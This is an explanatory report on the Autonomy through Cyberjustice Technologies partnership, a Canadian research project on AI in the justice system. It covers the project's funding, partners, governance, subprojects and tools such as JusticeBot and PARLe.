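# The Autonomy through Cyberjustice Technologies (ACT) partnership: funding, partners, organisation and results

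## What was the ACT partnership, who paid for it and how long did it last?

Autonomy through Cyberjustice Technologies (ACT) was a Canadian-led research partnership on artificial intelligence in the justice system. It ran from 2018 to 2025 and brought together about fifty researchers and more than forty organisations, including justice ministries, tribunals, law firms and software companies. Karim Benyekhlef, a law professor at Université de Montréal, directed it. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), Canada's federal agency for research in those fields, granted it about $2.5 million, and the partners were to contribute a further $4.3 million. (Sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) French documents use the initials AJC, for *Autonomisation des acteurs judiciaires par la cyberjustice*.

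ACT was based at the Cyberjustice Laboratory, a research centre at Université de Montréal that Benyekhlef founded in 2010 with Fabien Gélinas of McGill University. The Laboratory's staff run simulated hearings in experimental courtrooms and write open-source software for courts. In his *Introduction* to the essay collection *eAccess to Justice*, Benyekhlef uses "cyberjustice" to mean both using digital technology in resolving disputes, in or out of court, and linking everyone involved in a case through digital networks. ACT called these people and bodies "justice stakeholders", including litigants, lawyers, notaries, judges, courts and public agencies.

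Nearly all the public information about ACT comes from the Laboratory and its partners. The main outside checks on its aims and funding are SSHRC's list of awards and an article in the legal press.

### The problem and the plan

According to the ACT partnership's *Presentation*, the project began after its researchers and partners had watched companies that sell legal technology multiply over the previous two years. Their products included chatbots, programs that estimate the outcome of a lawsuit, "smart contracts" (agreements whose terms a computer program carries out automatically), and online dispute resolution (ODR), in which the parties negotiate, mediate or obtain a decision through an internet platform. Lawyers and judges were unsure how these tools would affect the balance of the legal system, and the partners wanted to find out before the tools spread further.

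Millan (2020), in *Université de Montréal AI initiative seeks to improve access to justice*, reports Benyekhlef's account of a class action in Michigan. Claimants launched it in 2017 after the state had relied on a program's output to accuse more than 40,000 people of unemployment-benefit fraud. According to the plaintiffs, the state took nearly US$100 million from them in tax refunds and garnished wages. The state's auditor general found that 93 per cent of the charges were spurious. "We cannot play the sorcerer's apprentice," Benyekhlef told Millan. He worried that after enough failures of this kind the public would reject all legal AI, including useful tools.

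The ACT partnership hypothesized that the new tools would increase autonomy, meaning the ability of justice stakeholders to understand the law and to enforce it. A tenant who learns from a chatbot that a rent increase is unlawful understands the law better, but to enforce it the tenant also needs an affordable way to make the landlord comply. The partnership also expected the tools to change how people prevent and settle conflicts, and to disrupt the legal professions. The hypothesis is loose because the project's description doesn't say how to measure either understanding or enforcement. A chatbot could easily leave its users more confident but no better informed. The second of the project's four stages was to examine whether the tools increased autonomy.

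The first stage was an inventory of existing uses of AI in the justice system. In the second, researchers would evaluate how those uses affected the autonomy of the people concerned. They would use the results to develop best practices that protect the parties' interests, and finally a governance framework, a set of rules and principles that could guarantee the fair use of AI in justice. Sixteen research units, or subprojects, shared the work, and some were to build and test their own tools. The ACT partnership also expected to train about 25 students a year in law and computer science.

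Amy Salyzyn, a University of Ottawa law professor who led one of the subprojects, saw early that the plan's first step, an inventory, would be difficult. She told Millan that she had once tried to catalogue the legal applications Canadians used, and that the list was out of date within a week. Many of the products were also proprietary, so it was hard to learn what they were and who was using them. She thought a typology of broad uses would stay current longer than a list of products. Gélinas also cited the speed of change as a reason for working closely with companies and public bodies, which knew what was happening in practice.

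### What came before: Towards Cyberjustice

ACT was the Laboratory's second large project. Benyekhlef also led the first, Towards Cyberjustice, which ran from 2011 to 2018. That project also had a $2.5 million SSHRC grant, which the Government of Canada (2011) announced on 16 March 2011. The grant came from the Major Collaborative Research Initiatives, an SSHRC programme for large teams of scholars.

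The earlier project dealt with the digitisation of courts through electronic filing, case management, videoconferencing and paperless hearings. Benyekhlef counts 36 researchers from twenty universities, in three working groups. The first surveyed the technology that courts around the world had adopted and examined how it affected values such as privacy and the public's right to information about court proceedings. The second looked for obstacles to digitisation. The third tried to design new procedures.

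The second group's answer shaped much of what came later. Since the late 1990s, governments had launched large programmes to computerise their courts, and many had failed. These programmes were run from the top down, cost a great deal at the outset and tried to replace everything at once. The intended users found the systems too complex and resisted them. According to Benyekhlef, plenty of suitable technology already existed, but psychological, social, cultural and political obstacles kept people from adopting it. The group's remedy was to involve ministries, bar associations and other users in the design from the start. Jacquelyn Burkell of Western University, who led the group, also warned against assuming that court technology necessarily improves access to justice, a warning that applies equally to ACT's hypothesis.

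The third group's work led to online dispute resolution, which became one of the Laboratory's main lines of research. In 2016 the Laboratory and Quebec's consumer protection office launched PARLe-OPC, a free mediation platform for consumers and merchants. The Scientifique en chef du Québec's *For a more accessible and innovative justice system* describes it as the first of several. Benyekhlef, the project's director, also sees the research as an influence on Quebec's new Code of Civil Procedure, under which courts and parties are to use appropriate technology whenever possible.

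ACT took over a good deal from its predecessor, Towards Cyberjustice. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Towards Cyberjustice* names Jane Bailey, Burkell and Gélinas as the leaders of that project's three working groups, and all three went on to lead working groups in ACT. ACT also inherited the Laboratory's software, the practice of starting with an inventory and the conviction that users must take part from the beginning. The Laboratory's book *A Tale of Cyberjustice* (2020) follows Towards Cyberjustice from its creation to its continuation in ACT. However, the subject had moved from digitised courts to AI, and the new grant belonged to a programme built around formal commitments from outside organisations.

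### How a Partnership Grant works

A Partnership Grant supports a formal alliance of universities and other organisations for four to seven years. In the first round, applicants submit an outline, and the successful ones receive up to $20,000 to work out the research questions, governance and partner agreements for a full proposal. Only they may enter the second round, in which expert panels assess each proposal, the applicants reply in writing and a multidisciplinary committee recommends which projects to fund.

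SSHRC pays at most $500,000 a year and $2.5 million in total. A project that drew the full annual amount would reach the total limit after five years, so a longer project has to average less than $500,000 a year.

Over the life of the grant, applicants must also secure contributions from sources other than SSHRC worth at least 35 per cent of what SSHRC provides, or $350,000 on a grant of $1 million. Partners can contribute cash or in-kind support, such as staff time, data, software or premises.

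These terms come from SSHRC's *Partnership Grants* description for the October 2025 competition, eight years after ACT's, but they probably applied in 2017 as well. An undated University of Guelph notice to its researchers, which appears to be older than SSHRC's 2025 text, gives the same two rounds, four to seven years, $2.5 million ceiling and 35 per cent. Another undated notice from the university adds the limit of $500,000 a year. The 2017 results are also consistent with these terms. In the award list for that year's competition, also titled *Partnership Grants*, the first seven projects each received between $2,454,113 and $2,500,000 over six or seven years, so applicants were evidently asking for as much as the ceiling allowed.

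Only the 2025 description includes a rule that, halfway through the grant, the host university must show that the 35 per cent is secure for the remaining years. SSHRC withholds further payments until it does.

### The budget

ACT's award was $2,499,244 over six years, an average of about $416,500 a year, which is well within the annual limit. SSHRC lists it under the French title, with Benyekhlef as project director and Université de Montréal as his institution.

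Cyberjustice Laboratory's launch announcement, *Autonomy through Cyberjustice Technologies and AI*, puts the partners' contributions at $4.3 million. With the $2.5 million grant, this makes a budget of $6.8 million, of which SSHRC was to supply 37 per cent and the partners 63 per cent. The programme's minimum contribution was 35 per cent of the grant, or $875,000, so the partners' contributions were nearly five times the required amount.

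Only $2.5 million of ACT's $6.8 million total was a grant. The rest came from the project's member organisations, which could contribute cash, employees' hours or access to a database. A notice on the City of Montréal's website, with the Cyberjustice Laboratory as its source, incorrectly describes the full amount as "a 6.8 million grant" from SSHRC and various partners. The $2.5 million figure is the appropriate one for comparing ACT with other federally funded research.

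The cash share of the $4.3 million is not public. The launch announcement gives no split, and neither does the ACT partnership's page about its partners, which describes what each kind of partner stood to gain. The University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, itself a partner, repeated the $4.3 million figure and promised to "commit resources" to the project and to spreading its results, but named no sum. The split matters for judging what resources the project really had, because the director can hire students and programmers of their choice with cash, while the project can use donated hours only for what the donor's staff know how to do. The donor and the university also decide between them what those hours are worth.

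There is also no public account of whether the promised sums arrived. ACT continued well past its halfway point, so if the 2025 rule on withheld payments already applied to it, SSHRC must at some stage have accepted that the 35 per cent was secure. That would be evidence for about $875,000, but not for the other $3.4 million, which the partners had offered beyond the minimum. The $4.3 million is best read as a plan announced at the start.

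This sum does not include a separate award from the same months. On 11 December 2017 the Laboratory announced in *2,6 M$ to Support Research in Cyberjustice & Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that the governments of Canada and Quebec were investing $2.6 million in its research infrastructure through the Canada Foundation for Innovation (CFI), which finances research equipment. Part of the money was for audiovisual technology and a virtual courtroom in the cloud, where researchers could stage immersive remote hearings. The rest was for equipment to collect judicial data and process it with algorithms.

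The $2.6 million was the cost of the whole infrastructure project. An annex to *Concours 2017 du Fonds d'innovation de la FCI* (2018), a press release from the office of Quebec's minister of higher education, lists a total of $2,605,399, with $1,042,159 from the CFI and $1,042,160 from Quebec. Together they covered 80 per cent, so about $521,000 had to come from other sources. ACT's researchers could use the Laboratory's courtrooms and computers, which the launch announcement mentions as an advantage on top of the $6.8 million. But the CFI project had its own title, funders and purpose, and adding it to ACT's budget would overstate the cost of the partnership by more than a third.

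### Six years that became seven

SSHRC's award was for six years. The Laboratory had put the project's website online by 25 January 2018, when it published *Presenting the ACT partnership research project* (2018). About a hundred researchers and partners from a dozen countries met in Montréal on 19 and 20 June 2018 to start the work. The ACT partnership's *First meeting of the ACT Research Partnership* (2018) reports that the working-group leaders promised there to deliver their results over the following six years, and that eight of the sixteen subprojects were to begin before the end of 2018. On that timetable, ACT would have finished in mid-2024.

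The partnership was behind schedule by its halfway mark. The launch meeting's third anniversary was in June 2021, but the ACT partnership (2022) held its mid-term conference on 4 to 6 October 2022, where it told participants that the team leaders would soon contact the subprojects about continuing the research. The closing conference followed on 15 and 16 October 2025, more than seven years after the launch. The Cyberjustice Laboratory wrote in its invitation to young researchers, *Call for Applications* (2025), that the event "marks the end of the ACT partnership".

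The pandemic is the most likely cause of the delay. SSHRC did extend other grants because of it. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists an extension, dated August 2021, to a Partnership Grant held by the Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières, as an "agency measure in response to COVID-19 pandemic". That grant began on 15 March 2018 and now runs to 31 March 2026. No such entry for ACT is known, so an official extension remains a reasonable guess. The pandemic may not account for all of the delay. In January 2020, before it reached Canada, the journalist Millan wrote that the four stages would take another five years, which would mean finishing in 2025, though Millan may have been rounding.

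ACT still had money in its last year. In June 2025, the Cyberjustice Laboratory offered to use project funds to pay for the travel and accommodation of three young researchers who would speak at the closing conference. Those funds could have been unspent SSHRC grant money or cash from the partners.

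## Who took part, and who made the decisions?

ACT had five kinds of partner organisation: institutional, community and social, business, industry, and academic. The partners included two justice departments and companies such as Microsoft and Thomson Reuters, but university researchers ran the project. Researchers filled six of the nine seats on the coordinating committee, and the partners jointly chose one member. People from universities headed nearly all the subprojects.

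### The five kinds of partner

SSHRC named 39 partners when it published the results of its 2017 competition. The ACT partnership's list on the Cyberjustice Laboratory's website had 42 names in March 2020. Thirty-four names appear on both lists. ACT's list has no category labels, but the names seem to follow the order of the five categories, and the grouping here is based on that order.

Some of the differences arise because SSHRC counted whole universities, while ACT counted centres within them. For example, SSHRC lists York University and the Université libre de Bruxelles, while ACT lists York's Winkler Institute for Dispute Resolution and the Perelman Centre in Brussels. One of ACT's 42 entries, "Droit des affaires" (business law), isn't an organisation's name. It may stand for DSL Avocats, a Montréal law firm on SSHRC's list.

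The institutional partners were public bodies. Both lists include the justice departments of Canada and Quebec, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, and the Tribunal administratif du Québec, which hears challenges to decisions by public authorities. Both also include Quebec's consumer protection office, the province's publisher of court decisions (SOQUIJ), and the Conseil de la magistrature du Québec, which handles complaints about judges. Another partner, the Condominium Authority of Ontario, is an administrative agency whose tribunal decides disputes between owners and condominium corporations. ACT planned to study the tribunal's online platform.

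There is less evidence that courts took part. Only ACT's list names the Cour du Québec, a provincial trial court, and the Courts Administration Service, which provides staff and offices for Canada's federal courts. They may have joined after the award, although the "Government of Canada" entry on SSHRC's list could refer to the Courts Administration Service. Neither list includes any other court.

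The ACT partnership expected these public bodies to better understand AI's effects on justice and be able to choose technology that complies with the law. In return, they could give researchers a place to test such technology. In its launch announcement, the Cyberjustice Laboratory expected partners to hold simulations of algorithms that the justice system might later adopt.

The community and social partners mostly help the public understand and use the law. They included Éducaloi, Community Legal Education Ontario (CLEO), the Public Legal Education Association of Canada, the consumer group Option consommateurs and the Canadian Forum on Civil Justice. ACT listed a French think tank, the Institut des hautes études sur la justice, alongside them. ACT promised these groups new tools and knowledge for helping litigants, and expected them to help the other partners make the justice system more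 accessible.

The confirmed partners in the business category, which meant the legal professions, are the law firm BCF and the Barreau du Québec, the province's bar association. ACT addressed its offer to "lawyers and notaries", but neither list includes a notaries' association. The project was to supply data for software that would change how lawyers work, and ACT reported that its business partners expected "an important competitive advantage" from taking part.

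The industry partners made or supplied legal technology. Besides Microsoft and Thomson Reuters, they included Lexum, Notarius, Savoir-faire Linux and Irosoft. Irosoft's *Gathering the leading experts in Montreal for 6 years of research* announced the company's participation. Two non-profit organisations are grouped with them: the Canadian Legal Information Institute, which runs a free database of court decisions, and MITRE, which operates research centres for the United States government. ACT wanted the partners' expertise in AI and data collection, and offered companies access to the people, knowledge and data they needed to build products for the justice system.

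That offer created a possible conflict of interest. The companies stood to gain customers and data from a project that would also recommend rules for their products. Their knowledge of what was technically feasible could make the rules more practical, but they had a commercial reason to prefer light regulation.

The academic category was the largest, with 15 of the 42 entries. Its members supplied most of the researchers and gained access to judicial data and to the other partners. Several independently confirm that they took part. The Winkler Institute's *Research* describes the institute as one of the academic partners working on online dispute resolution. The Center for Legal and Court Technology (CLCT) in Virginia announced its collaboration in *The “Autonomy through Cyberjustice Technologies” Research Project is launched*. The University of Ottawa lists its Centre for Law, Technology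 and Society and its common-law section as "institutional" partners, though both belong in ACT's academic category.

The host university also accounts for several of the partners. Université de Montréal, the Cyberjustice Laboratory, the university's Centre de recherche en droit public and its Lexum research chair each count as one partner. Benyekhlef both directed the Laboratory and held the chair. There are therefore fewer independent organisations than partners.

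Some organisations worked with the Laboratory without being ACT partners. At ACT's launch meeting, a speaker from the Laboratory helped present Procezeus, a chatbot for housing disputes being developed with the Régie du logement, then Quebec's rental tribunal. The Régie is on neither list. The Laboratory is also an observer in the Council of Europe's European Cyberjustice Network, but this doesn't make the Council an ACT partner.

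### How many took part

Published totals range from 39 to 46 partners and from 45 to 52 researchers. The figure of 46 partners accompanies a promotional video from the ACT Project, and the latest partner count is in the ACT Project's *Annual Conference*, an announcement of the closing event.

| Date | Where the figure appears | Researchers | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 competition | SSHRC, award list | 45 | 39 |
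| 2018 | Cyberjustice Laboratory, launch announcement | 45 | 42 |
| June 2018 | ACT partnership, account of the launch meeting | not given | 44 |
| September 2020 | ACT partnership, description of partners | not given | 42 |
| December 2021 | ACT Project, video announcement | 50 | 46 |
| July 2022 | ACT partnership, project description | 52 | 45 |
| September 2025 | ACT Project, closing conference | over 52 | 44 |

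SSHRC's count of 45 researchers includes 39 co-applicants and six collaborators, but not Benyekhlef. From 2020 onwards, the table gives the date each page was last updated, so a figure may be older than its date. Organisations may have joined and left, but ACT also seems to have updated some totals and not others. Even in 2018, it gave both 42 and 44. The figures support only approximate totals of more than forty partners and about fifty researchers.

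### Three working groups and sixteen subprojects

The sixteen subprojects belonged to three working groups, which ACT Project's *Organization* describes:

- Conflict Prevention had four subprojects, on tools for use before a case reaches court. They covered help for people who want to know their rights, predictions of trial outcomes for lawyers, decision support for tax authorities and police, and smart contracts.
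- Conflict Resolution had five, on settling disputes that have already begun. Their subjects were two online dispute resolution services, video hearings, tools for self-represented litigants, and decision support for judges and arbitrators.
- Governance and Policy had seven, on how to regulate and evaluate all these tools. They dealt with existing policies, marginalised people, performance indicators, ethics, privacy and open data, security, and a "roadmap" for digital transformation.

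Four professors led the groups. Jane Bailey and Jacquelyn Burkell led Governance and Policy together. Tom van Engers of the University of Amsterdam and Fabien Gélinas of McGill led the other two. Van Engers apparently led prevention and Gélinas resolution, since ACT's account of the launch meeting lists the leaders in that order.

The subproject heads ranked below them. An archived ACT Project list has fifteen names for the sixteen subprojects, so one person probably headed two. Nine worked in Canada, including three at Université de Montréal. The other six were Kevin Ashley in Pittsburgh, van Engers in Amsterdam, David Restrepo Amariles at HEC Paris, David Tait at Western Sydney University, Fredric Lederer at William & Mary Law School in Virginia, and Harold Epineuse at the Institut des hautes études sur la justice in France.

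People abroad led more than a third of the research units. This is better evidence that the project was international than ACT's phrase "42 international partners", which described a list of mostly Canadian organisations. The wider team also included researchers in Belgium, Spain, Italy, Finland and Japan, according to the ACT Project directory. However, almost all the public bodies were federal or from Quebec, Ontario or British Columbia, so Canadian institutions had the most direct access to the work.

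### The committee and the two assemblies

According to ACT Project's *Governance*, a Scientific Committee coordinated the whole project and met every month. It had nine members:

- six researchers from universities and research centres that were ACT partners
- one student and partner coordinator
- one partner representative
- one student representative

The committee was to make sure that each subproject began with sound theory and methods and a realistic plan for working with partners. It could therefore influence a subproject before the research started. The description leaves out the six researchers' names, how they were chosen and whether the committee voted.

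An Assembly of Partners and Researchers met once a year, and the partners' representatives used the meeting to appoint one person to the committee for the coming year. The Assembly itself had an advisory role, supporting the committee in its dealings with justice stakeholders and industry. A Student Assembly, open to every student working on ACT, was also to meet yearly and choose the student representative.

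The first two representatives took office at the launch meeting in June 2018. The ACT partnership reports that the participants appointed Marie-Claude Gervais, a lawyer at the Department of Justice Canada, to represent the partners and Karima Smouk, a doctoral student at the Laboratory, to represent the students. The partnership also held annual meetings in later years. LSTS, a research group on law, science and technology in Brussels, announced that at the June 2021 meeting its co-director Gloria González Fuster would chair a session on AI regulation in Europe, the United States and Canada.

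### How much say the partners had

More than forty partner organisations with differing interests shared only one of the committee's nine seats. Gervais, a federal government lawyer, represented software companies, consumer advocates and the Quebec bar as well as other public bodies. The partners appointed a representative each year, so a new one would have had about twelve committee meetings to learn the work and influence it.

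The academic partners had much more influence, because all six researchers on the committee came from partner institutions. They were also well represented among the subproject heads. Lederer worked with CLCT, Benoit Dupont was scientific director of the cybersecurity network SERENE-RISC, and Florian Martin-Bariteau directed Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society. All three organisations were partners. Epineuse was the only head from outside a university. No employee of a court, ministry, law firm or software company headed a subproject on the archived list.

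The other partners had their best chance of shaping the research inside the subprojects. At the launch meeting, each subproject's head ran a workshop where partners helped choose the objectives, case studies and milestones. Some partners also controlled things the researchers needed. For example, a study of a tribunal's online platform depends on the tribunal's cooperation, and SOQUIJ worked with researchers on a prototype for making Quebec's criminal court dockets easier to read, according to ACT Project's *À la une*. Such a partner can influence a study by deciding what data to share, whatever its share of the committee. Karl Branting, MITRE's chief scientist for computational law, worked on the first subproject, according to ACT Project's *News*.

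Not every partner took part in every subproject, though. The ACT Project page for the roadmap subproject, which Martin-Bariteau led, lists six partners: three academic, two institutional and one from industry. The roadmap was supposed to draw on feedback from every kind of stakeholder, yet the six include no community group or legal-profession partner. These groups may have contributed without being formal partners in the subproject.

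### Students

ACT planned to train about 25 students a year for six years. That amounts to about 150 student-years but fewer than 150 people, because a doctoral student usually stays for several years. The assemblies were meant to give students regular contact with the researchers who held the grant.

The total number of students trained is not known. The ACT Project directory names seven: six current or former students at Université de Montréal and one research assistant at Université Laval. The directory is incomplete, since it leaves out Smouk, the first student representative. It can't show whether ACT met its target or how many students worked with the subproject heads abroad.

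### The mid-term conference of October 2022

ACT had originally planned the conference for March 2022. It took place at the Cyberjustice Laboratory, whose team opened it with a presentation on JusticeBot, the Laboratory's platform for legal chatbots. Professors Daniela Piana of the University of Bologna and Joelle Pineau of McGill gave keynote talks. Five panels covered particular subjects, and a sixth was for students.

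Four of the five subject panels included someone from a partner outside the universities. Érik Bornmann of CLEO joined a discussion of how legal AI harms marginalised communities, and Michelle Mann of Justice Canada spoke on creating and managing court data. Emma Elliot of Lexum was on a panel about using AI to help litigants, and Branting of MITRE discussed the future of online dispute resolution. The fifth panel, on blockchain (a shared digital record that no single party controls), had only academics.

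These partners filled four of the 22 places on the subject panels. Academics and Laboratory staff filled most of the others, and three went to outside practitioners, including Paul Embley of the Nevada Supreme Court. Partners were more visible at the conference than on the Scientific Committee, where they had one seat. No one from the Quebec justice ministry, the Quebec tribunals or the bar was on a panel. They may have spoken from the audience, but the ACT partnership's summary doesn't cover audience comments.

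The summary also says the first panel "demonstrated" that legal AI can harm vulnerable people more than others. A panel can argue this, and Bornmann's organisation had direct experience helping the public with legal problems, but demonstrating it would require data on how different groups fare with the same tools.

Students had a more open route into the programme. The Cyberjustice Laboratory circulated a call for unpublished papers by master's and doctoral candidates on AI and access to justice, and offered four places. The four members of the student panel came from Bordeaux, Paris, Bologna and Montréal, and González Fuster moderated it. Three of the four came from universities on neither list of partners.

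## What did ACT study and build to help people prevent and settle disputes?

ACT had nine subprojects on conflict prevention and resolution. Their best-documented work concerns three online services for people without a lawyer. JusticeBot gives legal information to landlords and tenants in Quebec, PARLe helps consumers and merchants settle disputes, and Guided Pathways helps people in Ontario complete court forms. ACT supported the development of JusticeBot and mainly studied the other two, which are run by other organisations. There is little evidence on whether any of the three made users better able to enforce their rights.

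### Plans and results

Most subprojects were to produce some mix of inventories, case studies, best-practice guides and governance frameworks. The table compares those plans with the results reported on the Cyberjustice Laboratory's subproject pages and in a few other documents.

| Subproject and question | Head | Documented output | Plans without a known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which tools help the public avoid lawsuits? | Valentin Callipel | Inventory of AI tools for preventing conflict (2020) | Case studies on financial disputes and on legal education for teenagers |
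| 2. How reliable are programs that predict trial outcomes? | Kevin Ashley | Papers on rental decisions and case summaries; JusticeBot | Version of JusticeBot's rules for lawyers |
| 3. How can data help tax authorities, agencies and police decide when to act? | Tom van Engers | Articles on predicting tax rulings | Study of a Dutch immigration system; two inventories |
| 4. How should the law accommodate smart contracts? | David Restrepo Amariles | Symboleo, a language for specifying contracts | Smart contract for debt collection; two inventories |
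| 5. Why do disputes on PARLe settle? | Jean-François Roberge | Article on measuring users' sense of justice | User study; three inventories; guide; framework |
| 6. What can be learned from Ontario's online condominium tribunal? | Nicolas Vermeys | Articles on online dispute resolution | Two tribunal case studies; guide; framework |
| 7. Do video hearings seem fair to participants? | David Tait | None confirmed | Analysis of social and psychological effects |
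| 8. Do tools for self-represented litigants work? | Fabien Gélinas | Inventory of a US form-building tool (2021); evaluation guide | Results of two case studies |
| 9. When should judges and arbitrators use AI predictions? | Fredric Lederer | Initial search that found 93 tools; articles | Case study of COMPAS; guide; framework |

The heads of subprojects 4 and 7 are inferred from the order of names on the Cyberjustice Laboratory's archived list. Roberge isn't on that list and is probably the missing sixteenth head, which would mean nobody had to head two subprojects.

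The last column may understate the output in places, because ACT catalogues its inventories and guides separately and a work can exist without appearing on its subproject's page. The pages can also make the output look larger than it was, because they list "publications of researchers" regardless of who funded the research. Subproject 1's list even includes the Winkler Institute's annual report.

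### JusticeBot: from prediction to information

JusticeBot grew out of Procezeus, the rental chatbot presented at ACT's launch meeting. The Cyberjustice Laboratory made it a case study in subproject 2, on predicting trial outcomes. In 2019 Hannes Westermann, then a doctoral student at the Laboratory, worked with Ashley, Benyekhlef and Vern Walker to label the facts in past landlord-tenant decisions and train a model on them, but the model had difficulty predicting new cases. Westermann and Benyekhlef (2023) explain in *JusticeBot* that this is why their tool doesn't predict anything. Users judge for themselves how the law applies to their situation, with past decisions as a guide.

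One example is a landlord whose tenant often pays late but owes nothing today. Under article 1971 of the Civil Code of Quebec, a landlord can end a lease if the rent is more than three weeks late, or if the tenant is frequently late and the landlord suffers serious injury as a result.

The landlord first accepts a notice that the site doesn't give legal advice, then selects "My tenant does not pay their rent" and answers that the tenant isn't late now. The landlord must then decide whether the tenant is "frequently" late, a term the Code doesn't define. Summaries of earlier decisions appear with the question. In one, the judge found that seven late payments in twelve months were frequent, and in another, that two in three months were not.

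If the landlord answers yes and also confirms having suffered serious prejudice, the results page shows that the landlord may have the right to end the lease and lists outcomes in similar cases. Some judges ended the lease, while others ordered the tenant to pay on the first of the month from then on. The final page lists suggested next steps, such as speaking to a lawyer, negotiating or filing a claim.

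To build such a path, legal experts read past decisions and draw a flowchart of the steps that judges follow. Blocks that contain a legal test, such as whether the tenant often pays late, become questions for the user, while other blocks contain conclusions, such as the right to end the lease. The late-rent chart closely follows the Code, but judges sometimes add steps. In bedbug cases, the experts found that judges also consider whether the landlord acted quickly and whether the tenant cooperated, though the legislation mentions neither. As the experts read more decisions, they check that the chart still fits them.

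They then attach short case summaries to the blocks. A question can have up to ten summaries, five of cases where the judge found that the test applied and five where the judge found it didn't. They use machine learning only to search for cases. A program finds the 100 past cases with sentences closest in meaning to a question, and a person decides which to use. By May 2023 the rental tool had 127 test blocks and 146 conclusion blocks.

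A lawyer can check this kind of fixed chart line by line, but the user has to take the hardest legal step. JusticeBot treats a past case as similar if the judge made the same findings that the user expects, so a landlord who misjudges what counts as "frequently" gets the wrong cases and possibly the wrong conclusion. Westermann and Benyekhlef accept this as a deliberate trade-off. Users may also read the list of outcomes as odds, although people select the cases it includes and it may not reflect how often judges end a lease.

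### How well JusticeBot works

According to the 2023 paper, people used the tool more than 20,000 times and viewed over 140,000 pages between its launch on 20 July 2021 and 5 May 2023. Almost 90 per cent of users came from the website of the Tribunal administratif du logement, Quebec's housing tribunal, which had helped create the tool.

Over the last 60 days of that period, 52 per cent of both tenants and landlords chose "Other" when selecting their problem, either because JusticeBot didn't cover it or because they couldn't find the right option. These users spent only about 30 seconds on the site, and thousands described the problem they had wanted help with. If those two months were typical, about half of all uses ended without an answer.

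Only 35 users completed the survey at the end of a path, fewer than two for every thousand uses. Of these, 63 per cent (22 people) said they had received the information they needed to understand their situation, 66 per cent said they understood their possible next steps, and 89 per cent said they would recommend the tool. The group was small and self-selected, and nobody tested whether they had understood the law correctly or checked whether they later resolved their dispute. The survey therefore gives weak support to the first half of ACT's hypothesis, about understanding the law, and none to the second, about enforcing it.

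By the closing conference in October 2025, the total had passed 40,000 uses, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Experimenting AI Technologies to Enhance Judicial Actors' Autonomy*. The first 20,000 took about 21 months and the next 20,000 about 29, so use doesn't seem to have accelerated.

Westermann and Benyekhlef credit ACT, the Laboratory and its Lexum research chair with supporting their research, and the housing tribunal and Quebec's economy ministry with collaborating on it. The tribunal supplied past decisions in bulk and let the team reuse legal explanations from its website. The paper doesn't break down the costs.

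The Cyberjustice Laboratory (2026) planned to release a version of the tool in French and English in summer 2026, with a feature that helps users find the right place in a legal pathway. Westermann and a colleague had already built this feature, which could reduce the number of people who choose "Other", but the team had never added it to the public site. The Laboratory also planned prototypes that use generative AI to help users choose a path and to help experts write new ones. Its long-term plans included extending the tool to other areas of law and conducting an empirical study of access to justice.

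### PARLe

PARLe predates ACT. It began in autumn 2016 as a pilot involving the Cyberjustice Laboratory, Quebec's justice ministry and the consumer protection office (Office de la protection du consommateur). The Laboratory's *Publicly Funded Consumer ODR Is Now a Reality in Quebec* describes the pilot as a test of the idea that services like PARLe need public money and a clear incentive for retailers to take part. The Office made PARLe a permanent service in January 2021 and now operates it.

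A consumer can't go directly to the platform. They contact the Office, where an agent checks that the dispute is purely civil and that the merchant takes part in PARLe. The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Avis d'appel d'intérêt pour la constitution d'une banque de médiateurs civils accrédités*, a 2022 call for mediators, sets out four stages:

1. The consumer opens a file, describes the problem in an online form and proposes a solution.
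2. The two sides exchange offers, counter-offers and private messages.
3. If they can't agree, a mediator tries to help them, normally for no more than 30 days. The Office pays the mediator $165 per case, whether or not it settles.
4. If mediation fails, the Office sends the consumer the relevant articles of law and a form for a letter of formal notice, so that they can go to court.

Results are available for three dates. The first row below comes from a government press release in the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *PARLe* (2019), and the second from an undated article by the Scientifique en chef du Québec. The third gives a figure that the Office confirmed to a television programme, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *La facture* (2024).

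| Date | Consumers referred | Settled | Average time | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2019 | nearly 7,500 | 68% | 26 business days | 88% |
| Later, undated | 8,823 | 70% | about 22 days | 91% |
| November 2024 | not given | 76% | not given | not given |

These are good results for a free service, but the cases aren't typical of consumer disputes. The merchants had agreed to take part, and the Office had screened the complaints. Merchants who refuse to negotiate with anyone were presumably never on the platform. Results also vary by industry, and in 2024 only 56 per cent of automotive disputes settled. PARLe was to become mandatory for almost all new-car dealers from January 2025, so later figures will include less willing merchants and provide a better test. None of the three sources gives the number of people surveyed about satisfaction.

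The Scientifique en chef du Québec also repeats an estimate by the Laboratory, which built PARLe, that the platform is twelve times more cost-efficient than traditional mediation. The article doesn't explain the calculation.

ACT's own contribution was subproject 5, which ran from 2018 to 2021. The Cyberjustice Laboratory planned to study whether PARLe gave its users a sense of access to justice. Roberge published an article in 2020 on whether a "feeling of justice" is a useful measure of online dispute resolution, but the subproject's page has no results from applying that measure to PARLe's users. Such results would have helped to show whether people settled because the offer was fair or because they were tired of the dispute.

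Much of the writing about the platform also comes from people close to it. Vermeys and Acevedo Lanas discuss its success in *L'émergence et l'évolution des tribunaux virtuels au Canada*. Vermeys was the Laboratory's deputy director, and Acevedo Lanas was both ACT's scientific coordinator and PARLe's chief registrar.

### Ontario's Condominium Authority Tribunal

Unlike PARLe, Ontario's Condominium Authority Tribunal can impose a solution. It offers negotiation, then mediation and finally a decision by an adjudicator, all without a physical courtroom. Many people could use it. The Condominium Authority of Ontario's *Supporting Condo Communities Through Integrated Self-Help Tools* (2023) reports that 1.6 million people live in the province's condominiums.

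The tribunal opened in November 2017, before ACT's launch meeting, and ACT had no part in creating it. ACT called it "a Canadian first". Bhalla and Darling (2026) call it Ontario's first online tribunal and Canada's second in *No Pottery, No Bronze. Just Progress*. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal came earlier, though the Ontario authority describes its own as the first to be fully online.

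Subproject 6, which ran from 2019 to 2022, was to include a case study of each tribunal. Comparing them with PARLe could have shown whether people negotiate differently when an adjudicator may decide the case. The Cyberjustice Laboratory lists about a dozen publications for the subproject, mainly on PARLe and on online dispute resolution in the United States. The Ontario tribunal appears in none of their titles, though a 2019 article by Vermeys and Roberge on Canada's public services may discuss that tribunal.

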